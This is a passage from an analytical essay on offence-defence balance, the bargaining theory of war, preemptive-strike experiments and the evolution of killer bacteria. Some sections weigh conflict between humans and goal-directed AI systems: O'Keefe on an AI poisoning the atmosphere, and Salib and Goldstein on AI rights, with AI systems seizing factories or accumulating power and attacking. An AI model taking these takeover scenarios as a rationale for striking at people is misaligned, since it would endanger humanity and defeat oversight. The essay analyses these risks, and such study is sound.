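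Defence doesn't always win in the end. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military cases, and that missiles probably favour attack. If a city has one interceptor for each incoming missile and each interceptor works 90% of the time, each missile has a 10% chance of getting through. With ten of each, the chance that at least one missile gets through is 65%, and with a hundred of each, at least one almost certainly will. If a single hit can destroy what matters, equal growth on both sides helps the attacker. This differs from the software example, where the defender can eventually close every way in, because each new missile adds another chance that an interceptor will fail.

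An attacker who wants a profit may also give up before the defence is perfect. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models computer security and finds that the attacker's effort first rises as the defender spends more, then falls, and stops once spending reaches the "Price of Deterrence". Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument depends on defenders finding nearly all the flaws, whereas defenders in this model only have to make attacks unprofitable.

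### Has the balance changed much before?

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in the post *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that even revolutionary technology seldom gives attackers a lasting advantage. His main evidence is a graph of war deaths per person from 1400 to 2013. The rate swings widely from year to year but shows almost no long-run trend, despite the move from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. He adds that the cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s without cyberattacks overwhelming the internet, and that the cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks.

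Tabarrok suggests that the balance between attack and defence is stable because every attacker must also defend. An invader has to hold what it takes, and a hacker needs secure computers. Elsewhere he adds that defenders adapt. If $10,000 of drones could sink a $10 billion ship, the navy would buy any effective protection that cost less than the ship. The new weapon should therefore cost the navy no more than the price of the ship, provided that such protection exists and arrives in time.

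Cullen O'Keefe replies in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that deaths in war don't measure the balance between offence and defence. Strong defences may prevent some wars but make the remaining ones longer, as in the First World War, so very different balances could produce the same death rate. He thinks changes in territory would be better evidence. Four states now control about 30% of the world's land, far more than any four groups did 100,000 years ago, which suggests that conquest and consolidation have become more successful.

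A brief advantage can also be enough because, as O'Keefe observes, people who have been conquered or exterminated gain nothing when the balance later recovers. If an advantage is likely to be temporary, whoever holds it has a reason to attack before it disappears. O'Keefe has a conflict between humans and AI in mind, and he adds that an AI might not need protection against some of its own weapons, such as a poisoned atmosphere. Tabarrok's explanation would not apply in that case.

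O'Keefe also points out that the worst wars have become deadlier. The graph shows no wars that killed more than 100 people per 100,000 before 1600, but several in each century since. This may be partly because wars grew larger rather than because weapons became more destructive. A reader replied that the English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the population but hardly affected the world total, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once.

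O'Keefe's argument about temporary advantages is the most damaging to Tabarrok's case, because an average over six centuries includes recoveries that some victims never saw. Losses can also be low even when attackers are strong, since a count of burned cathedrals leaves out those that builders abandoned for fear of raiders.

### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows that cheap weapons can do great damage without winning territory. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones at bombers on distant airfields, from lorries it had smuggled into Russia. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. Even by the lower estimate, the aircraft destroyed were worth far more than the drones cost, but Ukraine gained no land from the raid and did not try to.

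Near the front, the same kind of weapon has helped whichever side was defending. Small drones can find and hit vehicles and soldiers many kilometres behind the line, so troops gathering for an assault can be attacked before it begins. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank that maps the fighting, estimated that Russia gained roughly 5,000 square kilometres in 2025, less than 1% of Ukraine. At that rate, Russia would need about a century to take the rest. Mines, fortifications and shortages of trained troops have also slowed the advance.

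Air raids on cities are different because the attacker doesn't need to hold territory. Ukraine's air force reported that Russia sent 810 drones and decoys on the night of 6–7 September 2025, and that it stopped 747 of them, about 92%. If Russia sent twice as many and Ukraine stopped the same share, twice as many would get through.

The cost ratio depends heavily on how Ukraine stops long-range attack drones. Common estimates put one of these drones at 20,000 to 50,000 dollars and a Patriot interceptor missile at around 4 million, or 80 to 200 times as much. An interceptor drone costs a few thousand dollars, so the defender may spend less than the attacker even if several miss for each one that hits. But the defender has to place interceptors around many targets, because the attacker chooses which to strike. The same war can therefore favour defence on the ground while the balance in the air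 changes with each new type of interceptor.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

AI can help attackers find flaws in software and help defenders find and repair the same flaws. In August 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of a contest between automated systems that find and repair flaws. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, and the systems found 54 of them and repaired 43, at an average cost of about 152 dollars a task. AI systems have improved since then, so finding and repairing flaws are probably both easier now.

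But a fix doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it. VulnCheck, a security firm, counted 159 flaws whose exploitation was first publicly reported in early 2025. Attackers had used 28% of them before the flaw was disclosed or within a day afterwards. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of the exploited flaws it studied in devices at the edge of their networks, and took a median of 32 days to do so.

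This delay undermines the part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve that favours defenders, where both sides find nearly all the flaws. In the example of ten flaws, an attacker has a 9% chance of getting in when both sides find 99% of them. If the defender finds 99% but repairs only 54% of those in time, the attacker's chance rises to 99.8%. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result also assumes companies will invest in defence. When both sides get better tools, a large technology firm may benefit, but a small hospital with old machines and no security staff becomes easier to attack.

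Attackers can also use AI to weaken the defences themselves. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) compares how much an extra unit of AI helps the attacker with how much an extra unit helps the defender. When neither has invested yet, the ratio is

R₀ = α/(δ₀s),

where α is the boost that a first unit of AI gives to attack and δ₀s is the protection that a first unit adds to defence. A ratio below 1 favours the defender. Once both have invested, it becomes

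R = h′(a)(1 + δ(a)ds)/(h(a)δ(a)s) + |δ′(a)|d/δ(a).

Here a and d are the attacker's and defender's investments, and h(a) is the strength of the attack. The effectiveness of defence, δ(a), falls as the attacker invests more, and h′ and δ′ are the rates at which h and δ change with a. The last term is the extra advantage the attacker gets from making defence less effective.

For example, suppose h(a) = 1 + 0.5a and δ(a)s = 1/(1 + 0.25a). The ratio starts at 0.5, so defence has the better return. When each side has invested 2 units, the ratio is about 1.2, so attack has the better return. If the attacker's AI had no effect on the defence, the ratio would have reached only 0.75. More investment can therefore favour defence at first and attack later, the reverse of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern. The equation alone cannot show which pattern real systems follow, because that depends on how quickly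 attackers learn to evade defensive tools.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to ask which side the balance favours, since people use "balance" to refer to spending, damage, vulnerability and several other things. It suggests looking instead for ways to help defence whatever the starting point. That is sensible, but such measures are hard to choose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that work on AI for defence may also speed up attack, and that its effect on the balance is sometimes unpredictable.

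Defending software has one lasting advantage over air defence. Shooting down a drone doesn't stop the next one, but a good repair permanently closes a flaw on every machine that installs it. Determined defenders could eventually find most of the remaining flaws if programmers add few new ones, but new flaws will keep appearing if programmers write code faster than anyone can check it. A published repair can also show attackers where the flaw was, which may put users who install it late in greater danger.

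## Why do agents fight when fighting costs them both?

A lord and a town that fight over a bridge lose soldiers and money, and may wreck the bridge. However the war ends, both would have done better to agree to the same result without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, calls this the central puzzle about war. The lord's strength and the lack of an authority to stop him don't explain the fighting, because a strong lord could collect most of the tolls just by threatening to attack. The security dilemma isn't a full explanation either, since two frightened neighbours would still save money by settling.

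### The range of settlements that beat fighting

In Fearon's example, two players can share 100 dollars if they agree on a split. Either can instead start a war, which costs each player 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of winning the whole 100. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 dollars to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 30.

The general version has two sides, A and B, and a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the war costs them c_A and c_B. War is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. If they settle, A gets a share x and B gets the rest.

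- A prefers the settlement if x > p − c_A.
- B prefers it if 1 − x > 1 − p − c_B, which is the same as x < p + c_B.

Every share between p − c_A and p + c_B therefore suits both sides better than fighting. Political scientists call this interval the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a settlement.

The range depends on strength, not fairness. If the lord has a 90% chance of winning and a siege would cost the town 0.2, the upper limit is 1.1, which is more than all the tolls, so the town would rather give them all up than fight. Bargaining is therefore much better at preventing destruction than at protecting weaker owners. In this case it saves the bridge, but the town loses its toll income.

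Fearon's result assumes that neither side likes to gamble, that they can divide the prize finely, and that nobody enjoys fighting for its own sake. It also treats each side as a single decision-maker who bears the losses from fighting. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) describes a ruling faction that is more likely to stay in office if it wins a war. The faction may choose a war that is bad for the country, because it can gain more from a large share of what is left after the war than from a small share of the larger peacetime total.

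### What the other side doesn't know

Suppose the lord and the town have even odds of winning and a war would cost the lord 0.1. He doesn't know whether it would cost the town 0.1 or 0.4, and thinks the two equally likely. He can safely demand 0.6 of the tolls, which the town will accept in either case. If he demands 0.9, the town will accept if war would cost it 0.4 and fight otherwise. The larger demand gives him 0.9 half the time and a war worth 0.4 the other half, an average of 0.65, so he takes the risk. Half the time he gets a war he would have avoided had he known the town's costs.

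The town can't convince the lord just by saying it is ready for war, because a town that dreaded war would say the same. A convincing signal has to involve a sacrifice that a bluffer wouldn't make, and such signals, like mobilising an army, may themselves make war more likely.

Fearon finds this problem in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador on 21 July that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier, and the warning did little to change minds in Berlin. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese knew much more about both armies, but Russia had no reason to believe them, and explaining their plan would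 have spoiled it.

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Powell objects that if ignorance causes a war, the war should end once the fighting has shown each side what the other can do. Yet of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Before the Second World War, Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler, because it realised that nothing it was prepared to concede would satisfy him.

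### Goods that nobody can divide

If a good has to go entirely to one side, there may be no division that both sides prefer to fighting. A dispute over which prince would rule Spain set off the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Only one could be king, and Fearon doubts that anyone suggested the candidates take turns.

Fearon accepts that indivisible goods can cause war but thinks they explain few wars, because the side that gives way can usually take money or another concession instead. Rivals can also draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out building contracts. Powell argues that indivisible goods are not a separate cause of war at all. If the lord and the town each have an even chance of winning a bridge that only one of them can hold, and war would destroy 40% of its value, then war is worth 0.3 of the intact bridge to each. A coin toss is worth 0.5, because it gives each the same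 chance and destroys nothing.

The coin toss fails for another reason. Whoever loses has nothing, and can still go to war for an expected payoff of 0.3. Both sides know this beforehand, so neither can trust the other to accept the result. On Powell's account, the obstacle to peace is that nobody can make the loser keep the agreement, even though sacred sites and thrones may also be hard to share.

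### Promises that a stronger party will break

A commitment problem arises when an agreement would leave both sides better off, but at least one of them would later gain by breaking it. It can arise even when both sides are fully informed and neither is malicious.

A town disputing a bridge's tolls with its lord would win a war 70% of the time today. Next year the lord will finish a castle, and the town's chance will fall to 30% for good. War would permanently destroy a fifth of the bridge's value. If the town fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the tolls each year. If it waits, the lord will be able to expect the same 0.56 from a war of his own and won't settle for less, so the town can keep at most 0.44 a year from then on.

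The lord would gladly promise the town 0.6 of the tolls forever, since a war today would leave him with an average of only 0.24. But once the castle stands he can demand more, and the town knows it. He can offer all of this year's tolls as compensation, but even that may not be enough.

Whether it is enough depends on how much the town cares about the future. With a discount factor of γ, fighting now is worth 0.56/(1 − γ) to the town, and waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.44γ/(1 − γ). Fighting is better when γ is above about 0.79, so a far-sighted town goes to war where a short-sighted one would take the money and keep the peace. This counts against the view that agents with long horizons will avoid destruction, because the town attacks to protect its long-run options.

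Fearon stresses that the declining side may fear only the peace it will have to accept later, not an attack. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war rather than a war of conquest. If Taylor was right, this is the most important of the three problems in practice.

Powell gives a general condition for this kind of failure. Let M₁ and M₂ be what the rising and declining sides could each secure by fighting, and B the full value of the prize, all added up over the future. Bargaining breaks down when

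γM₁(next year) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)].

The left side is how much stronger the rising party becomes by waiting, and the right side is what the two parties would save by not fighting. If both are very patient, the two amounts can be compared as yearly averages. In the example, the lord's prospects rise from 0.24 to 0.56, a gain of 0.32, while peace saves only 0.2. If war destroyed 30% of the bridge's value instead of 20%, the gain would be 0.28 and the saving 0.3, so the two parties could settle.

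The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If the lord's strength grew a little each year, the town could accept slightly worse terms each time and would never have enough reason to fight in any single year. Fearon also points out that a rising side may benefit from limiting its own growth. For example, the lord could leave his castle half built or let the town garrison it.

Sometimes the thing in dispute is a source of military strength. Powell mentions the Golan Heights, high ground that Israel captured from Syria in 1967. A side that gives up such ground will be weaker in the next negotiation. But Fearon showed in a later model that this need not cause war if each small concession shifts the military balance only slightly. The weaker side retreats step by step and never finds it worthwhile to fight. War becomes possible when one more concession, such as giving up a mountain pass,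 would change the balance abruptly.

Powell also shows that war can break out without any change in strength if, as in Trager's model, deterrence costs more than fighting. Suppose two very patient states each spend 15% of their combined resources on deterring the other. Ignoring any advantage to the attacker, at least one will prefer war if it would destroy less than 30% of those resources. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or to some form of dictatorship.

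Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) point out that these explanations don't show why two sides that couldn't trust each other's promises before a war could trust them afterwards, unless one side has wiped out the other. Most wars end well short of that, so the explanations account better for how wars begin than for how they stop.

### Striking first

An agent has a first-strike advantage when attacking before it is attacked improves its prospects. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to hold back. Repeated meetings don't help, because the one who is shot can't punish the other later.

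Suppose each side wins with probability 0.65 if it strikes first and 0.35 if the other side does. A will hold back only if its share is at least 0.65 minus its losses from war. B will hold back only if A's share is no more than 0.35 plus B's losses. No division satisfies both sides if the first-strike advantage, the 0.30 gap between these probabilities, is larger than their combined losses.

| Cost of war to each side | A needs at least | B allows at most | Peaceful divisions |
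|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | None |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Only an exact half |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Anything from 0.45 to 0.55 |

When war costs each side 0.1, both would prefer an even split to a war in which they attacked simultaneously, but each would gain by breaking the agreement and attacking first. When war costs each side 0.2, neither would gain by attacking first. A stable division exists only if the two sides' costs add up to at least the gap between a side's chance of winning when it attacks first and its chance when it is attacked first, which here is 0.3. Powell explains this as another shift in power, since a side that holds back gives its opponent the chance to strike first.

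Destructive weapons can therefore support peace, provided that the side that strikes first also suffers. Suppose the first strike disarms the victim, so that war costs the victim 0.2 but the attacker only 0.05. A now needs at least 0.60 and B allows at most 0.40, so again there is no deal that both would accept. However terrible the war is for the victim, an attacker is restrained only by the harm it would itself suffer after a successful surprise attack. This is why forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate matter so much.

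Fearon shows that if attacking first saves money but doesn't improve the odds of winning, the bargaining range narrows but doesn't close. A technology that makes both total victory and total defeat more likely may even widen the range, which is why he doubts that easy conquest causes war.

He also doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war by themselves. European leaders in 1914 thought that attacking first would help a great deal, but they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. The advantage probably did more harm by narrowing the range of settlements that both sides preferred to fighting, so that misjudgements and ambiguous moves that might otherwise have been harmless led to war.

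### When each fears that the other will strike

Two sides may attack each other even if neither would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling imagined a householder with a gun who comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both may want only for the burglar to leave. But each may shoot because he expects the other to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

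Fearon considers a spiral of fear an unlikely cause of war between two states, because they could talk and both want the same outcome. He cites Powell's 1989 argument that no such spiral exists between rational opponents. Real people may be less sure of each other's rationality.

In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) tested this with a game between two strangers, each with a button. In the standard version, each started with 1,500 yen and had 60 seconds to decide whether to press. If neither pressed, both kept all their money. If one pressed first, that player paid 100 yen, and the other lost 1,000 yen and could no longer press. The attacker received none of the lost money, so pressing gained them only safety from attack.

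*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) reports that almost half the players in this version pressed the button. In a second version, players with a working button faced opponents without one and so had nothing to fear. Only one of these 26 players pressed it. This is strong evidence that most attackers in the first version acted from fear rather than spite.

Simunovic's *The Preemptive Strike Game* describes holding back as clearly the better choice. It is better for the pair, but the best choice for one player depends on what the other will probably do. If the other player presses with probability q and both are equally fast, pressing yields 1,400 − 450q yen on average and waiting yields 1,500 − 1,000q, so pressing is better once q is above about 18%. Almost half of the players did press, which justified the fear that led them to press. A player who cared only about money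 and guessed the others' behaviour correctly would have pressed too.

The 2017 experiment repeated the game with 176 students at Hokkaido University and milder stakes. Each student had 1,000 yen, about nine dollars, and an attack cost the victim 500 yen. By the same calculation, pressing leaves a player better off only if the chance of being attacked is above a third. Only 19.3% of the students pressed, so waiting was the better choice. The experimenters had also sorted students into groups by their taste in paintings, and attack rates were identical whether the two players were in the same group or different ones. The 2013 study found similar rates, with 32% attacking members of the other group and 29% attacking their own.

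The lower attack rate fits the idea that people attack more readily when they have more to lose from being attacked. But the two experiments differed in other ways, including the time allowed, so the smaller damage may not fully explain the lower rate. The players couldn't talk in either experiment, and talking is the remedy Fearon would recommend.

### Attackers, defenders and people who enjoy destruction

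When a whole group has to fight, its members may each leave the work to the others. De Dreu, Gross and colleagues (2016), in *In-group defense, out-group aggression, and coordination failures in intergroup conflict*, studied whether this hampers attackers or defenders more. They set groups of three attackers against groups of three defenders, with 276 people and 92 contests in all. Each person received some money and chose how much to spend on their group's fighting strength. They did not get that money back, whatever the result. If the attackers spent more than the defenders, they took what the defenders had left. Otherwise everyone kept the money they had not spent.

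The defenders contributed more, coordinated better, and survived about 70% of the attacks. When the members of a group decided one after another instead of at the same time, attackers coordinated better and won about twice as often. De Dreu and colleagues found similarly low success rates for hunting animals, hostile takeovers and wars between states.

This is some of the best experimental support for the premise that agents who stand to lose will side with preservation. It weakens the worry that the townspeople would all leave the night watch to their neighbours. But the groups had only three members, far fewer than a town of three thousand, and a defender who contributed too little could lose everything she had kept. Each unit of defence also cancelled one unit of attack. If one unit of attack cancelled a hundred units of defence, good coordination would not save the defenders. And a lone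 attacker, such as the ferryman who wants to burn the town's bridge, doesn't need to coordinate with anyone.

Some people will also destroy things for no gain. This can eliminate the bargaining range, because a side that enjoys the damage has a lower, possibly negative, cost of war. Suppose A and B have even odds and war costs each of them 0.1, but B gets pleasure worth 0.3 from hurting A. B will now fight unless A accepts less than 0.3, while A will fight rather than accept less than 0.4. No split satisfies both, even though they have no secret information and could trust each other's promises completely.

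Abbink and Sadrieh (2009), in *The pleasure of being nasty*, measured this taste for destruction with the joy-of-destruction game. In each round, two players receive money and simultaneously decide how much of the other's to destroy, with no financial gain from doing so. In one version, the experimenters also destroyed some money at random, so victims could not tell whether their partner was responsible. Players in that version destroyed money in almost 40% of their decisions. When each player could see what the other had done, destruction was rare and soon stopped. Improbable Research's *The pleasure of being nasty* (2016) attributes this to fear of retaliation.

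A follow-up, *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009), used a single round in which players could pay to destroy the other player's money. They did so significantly more often when there was a chance the money would be lost anyway, although this gave them no strategic reason to destroy it. People may find it easier to do harm when they can tell themselves it would have happened without them.

Concealment is the most likely reason the 40% is so much higher than the one attacker out of 26 in the preemptive strike game. In that game, the only player with a working button had to pay to press it, and the victim would know where the loss came from. Mutual restraint may therefore depend less on good will than on whether victims can identify who harmed them.

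All these experiments used small sums that the players had just been given. The comparisons between versions are more informative than the percentages, because the stakes and the type of player were much the same in each. They show that fear alone can make people attack and that secrecy makes spite more common. They don't measure how many people would choose destruction outside the laboratory, so the 40% is not an estimate of Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual". High stakes might make people more careful, or much more afraid of being struck first. The players also didn't face permanent elimination, the risk that makes the gunslingers' position so hard to escape.

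### Can contracts and property keep the peace?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to humans and advanced AI systems with goals of their own. They argue that under today's law the two would probably face a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as companies can. Both sides could then profit from many small trades, which either would lose by attacking. Salib and Goldstein think a bare right not to be needlessly harmed, like the protection some animals have, would have little effect.

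Trade could remove the gain from attacking a peaceful partner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side gets 3 if both hold back. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Now suppose that peace also allows trade worth 2 to each side over the years. Holding back together is then worth 5 to each, so neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner for 4.

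But each side would still do better to attack if it expected an attack, because 1 is more than 0. With these numbers, it would attack if it thought the chance of being attacked was above one half. Contracts would have turned the prisoner's dilemma into something like the preemptive strike game, where peace is possible but either side may attack because it fears being attacked.

Fearon's gunslinger example suggests a more serious objection. Repeated dealings deter someone from eliminating a partner only if the partner is worth more to him alive. Contracts therefore protect a trading partner only while nobody can replace what that partner supplies. If AI systems could take over human factories and do the work themselves, they might lose very little trade by attacking. If trade is worth only 0.5 to a side, that side gets 3.5 from peace and 4 from attacking, so it attacks. The same calculation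 applies to humans who could seize the machines and keep them running.

The other difficulty is enforcement. A human court can make an AI system honour a contract only while humans are strong enough to carry out the court's orders. If AI systems were quickly becoming stronger, humans would be like the town watching the lord build his castle, and might doubt that a contract signed today would still bind the AI systems later. In Powell's terms, the trade that a war would interrupt adds to what both sides save by keeping the peace. This trade prevents war only if the total saving is larger than the shift in power. Legal rights don't slow that shift, and might even speed it up, because an AI system that can own property can also accumulate it.

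## Has open-ended evolution favoured cooperators or killers?

Living things have competed for more than three billion years without courts or contracts, and evolution has kept producing new forms. This is the longest-running test of whether open-ended processes work against destruction, and the result is mixed. Biologists estimate that multicellular life, in which cells stop reproducing on their own, arose at least 25 times. But toxins that kill rival bacteria occur in almost every major bacterial lineage, and at least 35% of the strains in collections of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* make colicins, one family of these toxins.

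### When killing pays

A colicin-producing bacterium carries one gene for the toxin and another that makes it immune. A cell releases the toxin by bursting, which kills it, but only a small fraction of producers do this. Producers also grow more slowly than the sensitive strains they poison, so the killing must benefit them somehow.

Whether evolution favours killer bacteria depends on how freely the cells mix. In *Structured habitats and the evolution of anticompetitor toxins in bacteria*, Chao and Levin (1981) grew killers and sensitive cells together in liquid and in soft agar, a jelly that holds cells in place. In liquid, the killers became more common only if they made up more than about 2% of the population. In agar, they became more common even when they started as one cell in a million.

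In liquid, killers gain on sensitive cells only when they exceed a threshold share of the population. As an invented example, suppose killers leave 5% fewer descendants in each round of growth, and each 1% of killers in the flask poisons 2.5% of the sensitive cells. The killers then gain only if they poison more than 5% of their rivals, so they must make up more than 2% of the population. The food left by the dead cells doesn't give killers an advantage, because every survivor in the flask can reach it. If 100 killers among a million sensitive cells kill 1,000 of them, the killers' share of the spare food is enough for about a tenth of a cell.

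In agar, each colony descends from a single cell. A killer colony poisons the sensitive cells around it, and its own members get most of the food this frees, which makes up for their slow growth. In Chao and Levin's agar, the killers' share of the population grew even when sensitive cells outnumbered them by up to a million to one. Destruction did go against more agents in this population, as Ryo claims, but that did not stop the killers from spreading.

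The cell that bursts to release the toxin gets none of the food, but its relatives do, and they are immune to the toxin. *Social evolution in micro-organisms and a Trojan horse approach to medical intervention strategies* therefore classes toxin release as spite, meaning behaviour that harms both the actor and its victim. But *The territorial nature of aggression in biofilms* points out that the same behaviour is cooperation towards the killer's clonemates.

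Theory predicts that toxin production will peak when a cell's neighbours are a mixture of relatives and strangers. With few relatives nearby, killing benefits few cells that share the killer's genes, and with few strangers there are few cells to kill. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* describes experiments with toxin-producing parasites in which mixed infections killed fewer hosts than single-strain infections did. This was probably because the strains held back each other's growth, so conflict between parasites can benefit their host.

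Keeping cells in place can also protect the victims. *Droplet printing reveals the importance of micron-scale structure for bacterial ecology* explains that if the two strains live in separate patches, killing may be confined to the boundaries. About 4% of the cells in a square patch of 100 by 100 are on the edge, compared with 36% in a patch of 10 by 10. A rare killer therefore benefits from having its own territory, but may advance slowly against large blocks of sensitive cells.

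### A third strain

Some bacteria resist colicin without producing it. They grow faster than killers because they don't carry the toxin genes, but more slowly than sensitive cells because the changes that keep the toxin out also make it harder to take in food. The three strains form a game of rock–paper–scissors: killers poison sensitive cells, sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones, and resistant cells outgrow killers.

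In 2002 a team of biologists reported growing all three strains together for a week, or about 66 generations. On some agar plates, they moved the bacteria to fresh agar each day without disturbing the pattern of patches. All three strains survived, and photographs showed the patches chasing one another across the plate. In shaken flasks, the sensitive strain and then the killers fell below the level the team could detect, leaving only the resistant strain. The same thing happened on agar plates when the team scrambled the pattern at each transfer, which shows that the mixing caused the collapse rather than the liquid.

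In the flasks, the killers started at about a quarter of the population, well above Chao and Levin's threshold, and quickly eliminated the sensitive cells. In doing so they caused their own defeat, because only the sensitive cells could hold back the resistant strain, which then outgrew the killers. On the undisturbed plates, the killers could wipe out only the sensitive cells near them. All three strains survived there even though the killing never stopped, which is evidence that diversity can last alongside destruction.

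*Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community* examines whether a strain could evolve to spare its victims. A restrained player is less likely to go extinct, because its victims keep its enemy in check. Within a patch, though, a more aggressive variant may crowd out the restrained one before this benefit arrives. Limited movement can help restraint evolve, because an aggressive patch that destroys its victims too fast then suffers the consequences itself. This is probably the closest bacteria come to Ryo's argument, and it requires the destroyer to bear the consequences of destruction.

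It is less clear how well these results apply outside the laboratory. In *Antibiotic-mediated antagonism leads to a bacterial game of rock–paper–scissors in vivo*, Kirkup and Riley found signs of the same cycle among bacteria in mouse intestines, but The Scientist's *Bacterial rock-paper-scissors* reported that some researchers were unconvinced.

### Clusters of cooperators

Cooperators also benefit from staying close to one another. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May published a model in which each square of a grid holds a player who always cooperates or always defects. When two cooperators meet, each scores 1. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector scores b, which is more than 1, and the cooperator gets nothing. Two defectors also get nothing. In the main version, each player meets its eight neighbours and itself, and the highest scorer among those nine then takes over that player's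 square.

If players met at random, defectors would always score b times as much as cooperators and would take over. On the grid, a three-by-three block of cooperators surrounded by defectors grows if b is below 2, because a cooperator in the middle of one side scores 6, while the best-placed defector touches three cooperators and scores 3b. A three-by-three block of defectors surrounded by cooperators spreads if b is above 1.8, because each corner defector touches five cooperators and scores 5b, while a cooperator with only cooperators around it scores 9. Between 1.8 and 2, each side can invade the other, and the patterns on the grid keep shifting while the share of cooperators settles at about 32%.

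Clusters protect these cooperators from defectors, who take without giving. But the defectors can't poison anyone, and no square is ever left empty or ruined. The agar experiments suggest that if players have a weapon, clustering may help attackers as much as cooperators, because it keeps the gains from killing as local as the gains from helping.

### Parasites and cheats in Tierra

Bacteria in a flask have a limited range of strategies. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, wanted to see what would evolve if he set no goal. He wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and placed it in a simulated computer called Tierra, which had memory for 60,000 instructions. Random errors changed the copies. When memory was 80% full, a routine called the reaper began removing programs, generally starting with the oldest and those that made the most mistakes.

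None of the later forms in this table was part of Ray's design.

| Program | Instructions | How it lives |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copies itself |
| Parasite | 45 | Has no copying code and runs a neighbour's |
| Immune host | 79 | Copies itself and resists the 45-instruction parasite |
| Second parasite | 51 | Gets past the immune host's resistance |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Seizes a parasite's processor and uses it to make copies of itself |
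| Social program | 61 | Can copy itself only beside similar programs |
| Cheat | 27 | Sits between social programs and captures control as it passes from one to the next |

A single changed bit could produce the first parasite. The change made a program treat a marker in its middle as its end, so its offspring lacked the copying code. Parasites did their hosts no direct harm but competed with them for space. When hosts became scarce, the parasites could no longer find copying code and died off, and the hosts recovered.

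In Tierra, cooperation appeared after the hyper-parasites had driven the parasites extinct. The surviving programs were closely related, and some evolved to depend on their neighbours, which let them become 24% shorter than the ancestor. This dependence immediately created a new opportunity for exploitation, and cheats evolved to take advantage of it.

Exploiters could also increase diversity. Ray started one community with programs of 20 sizes, and only the eight smallest sizes were left after 30 million instructions. When he repeated the run with a parasite added, 16 sizes, including the parasite, remained after a slightly longer time. Some communities in other runs died out, apparently because copying errors had built up in long programs or because he had raised the mutation rate, not because parasites had wiped out their hosts.

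Tierra provides little evidence about outright destruction, because its rules prevented it. A program could read or run another's code but could not write over it. Ray compared this protection to a cell membrane, and added it because coherent structures in earlier simulations had demolished one another on contact. The operating system enforced the protection, and no program could attack the operating system. The inventiveness Ray observed is therefore evidence about how programs compete when they can exploit one another's code but an authority keeps that code safe from being overwritten. A contested environment has no such authority.

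### How separate units became one

Animals, plants and ant colonies all consist of units whose ancestors lived separately. The mitochondria that supply energy to animal and plant cells, for instance, descend from free-living bacteria. Biologists, following John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, call the changes that joined such units major transitions. After such a transition, units that once reproduced alone can reproduce only as part of a larger whole.

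These transitions do not show that evolution generally tends to build larger partnerships. In *The major evolutionary transitions*, Szathmary and Maynard Smith (1995) said there was no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex over time, and no empirical evidence that they do. Bacteria have remained single cells for billions of years and are still among the most abundant organisms on Earth.

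Times Higher Education's *Selfish rebels in a parliament of genes*, a review of the two biologists' 1995 book, singles out the obvious difficulty: why doesn't competition among the parts wreck the whole? A large part of the answer is kinship. A helper's genes can spread through the relatives it helps, and Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, gives the condition for helping to raise siblings instead of having offspring as

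b × r(siblings) > c × r(offspring).

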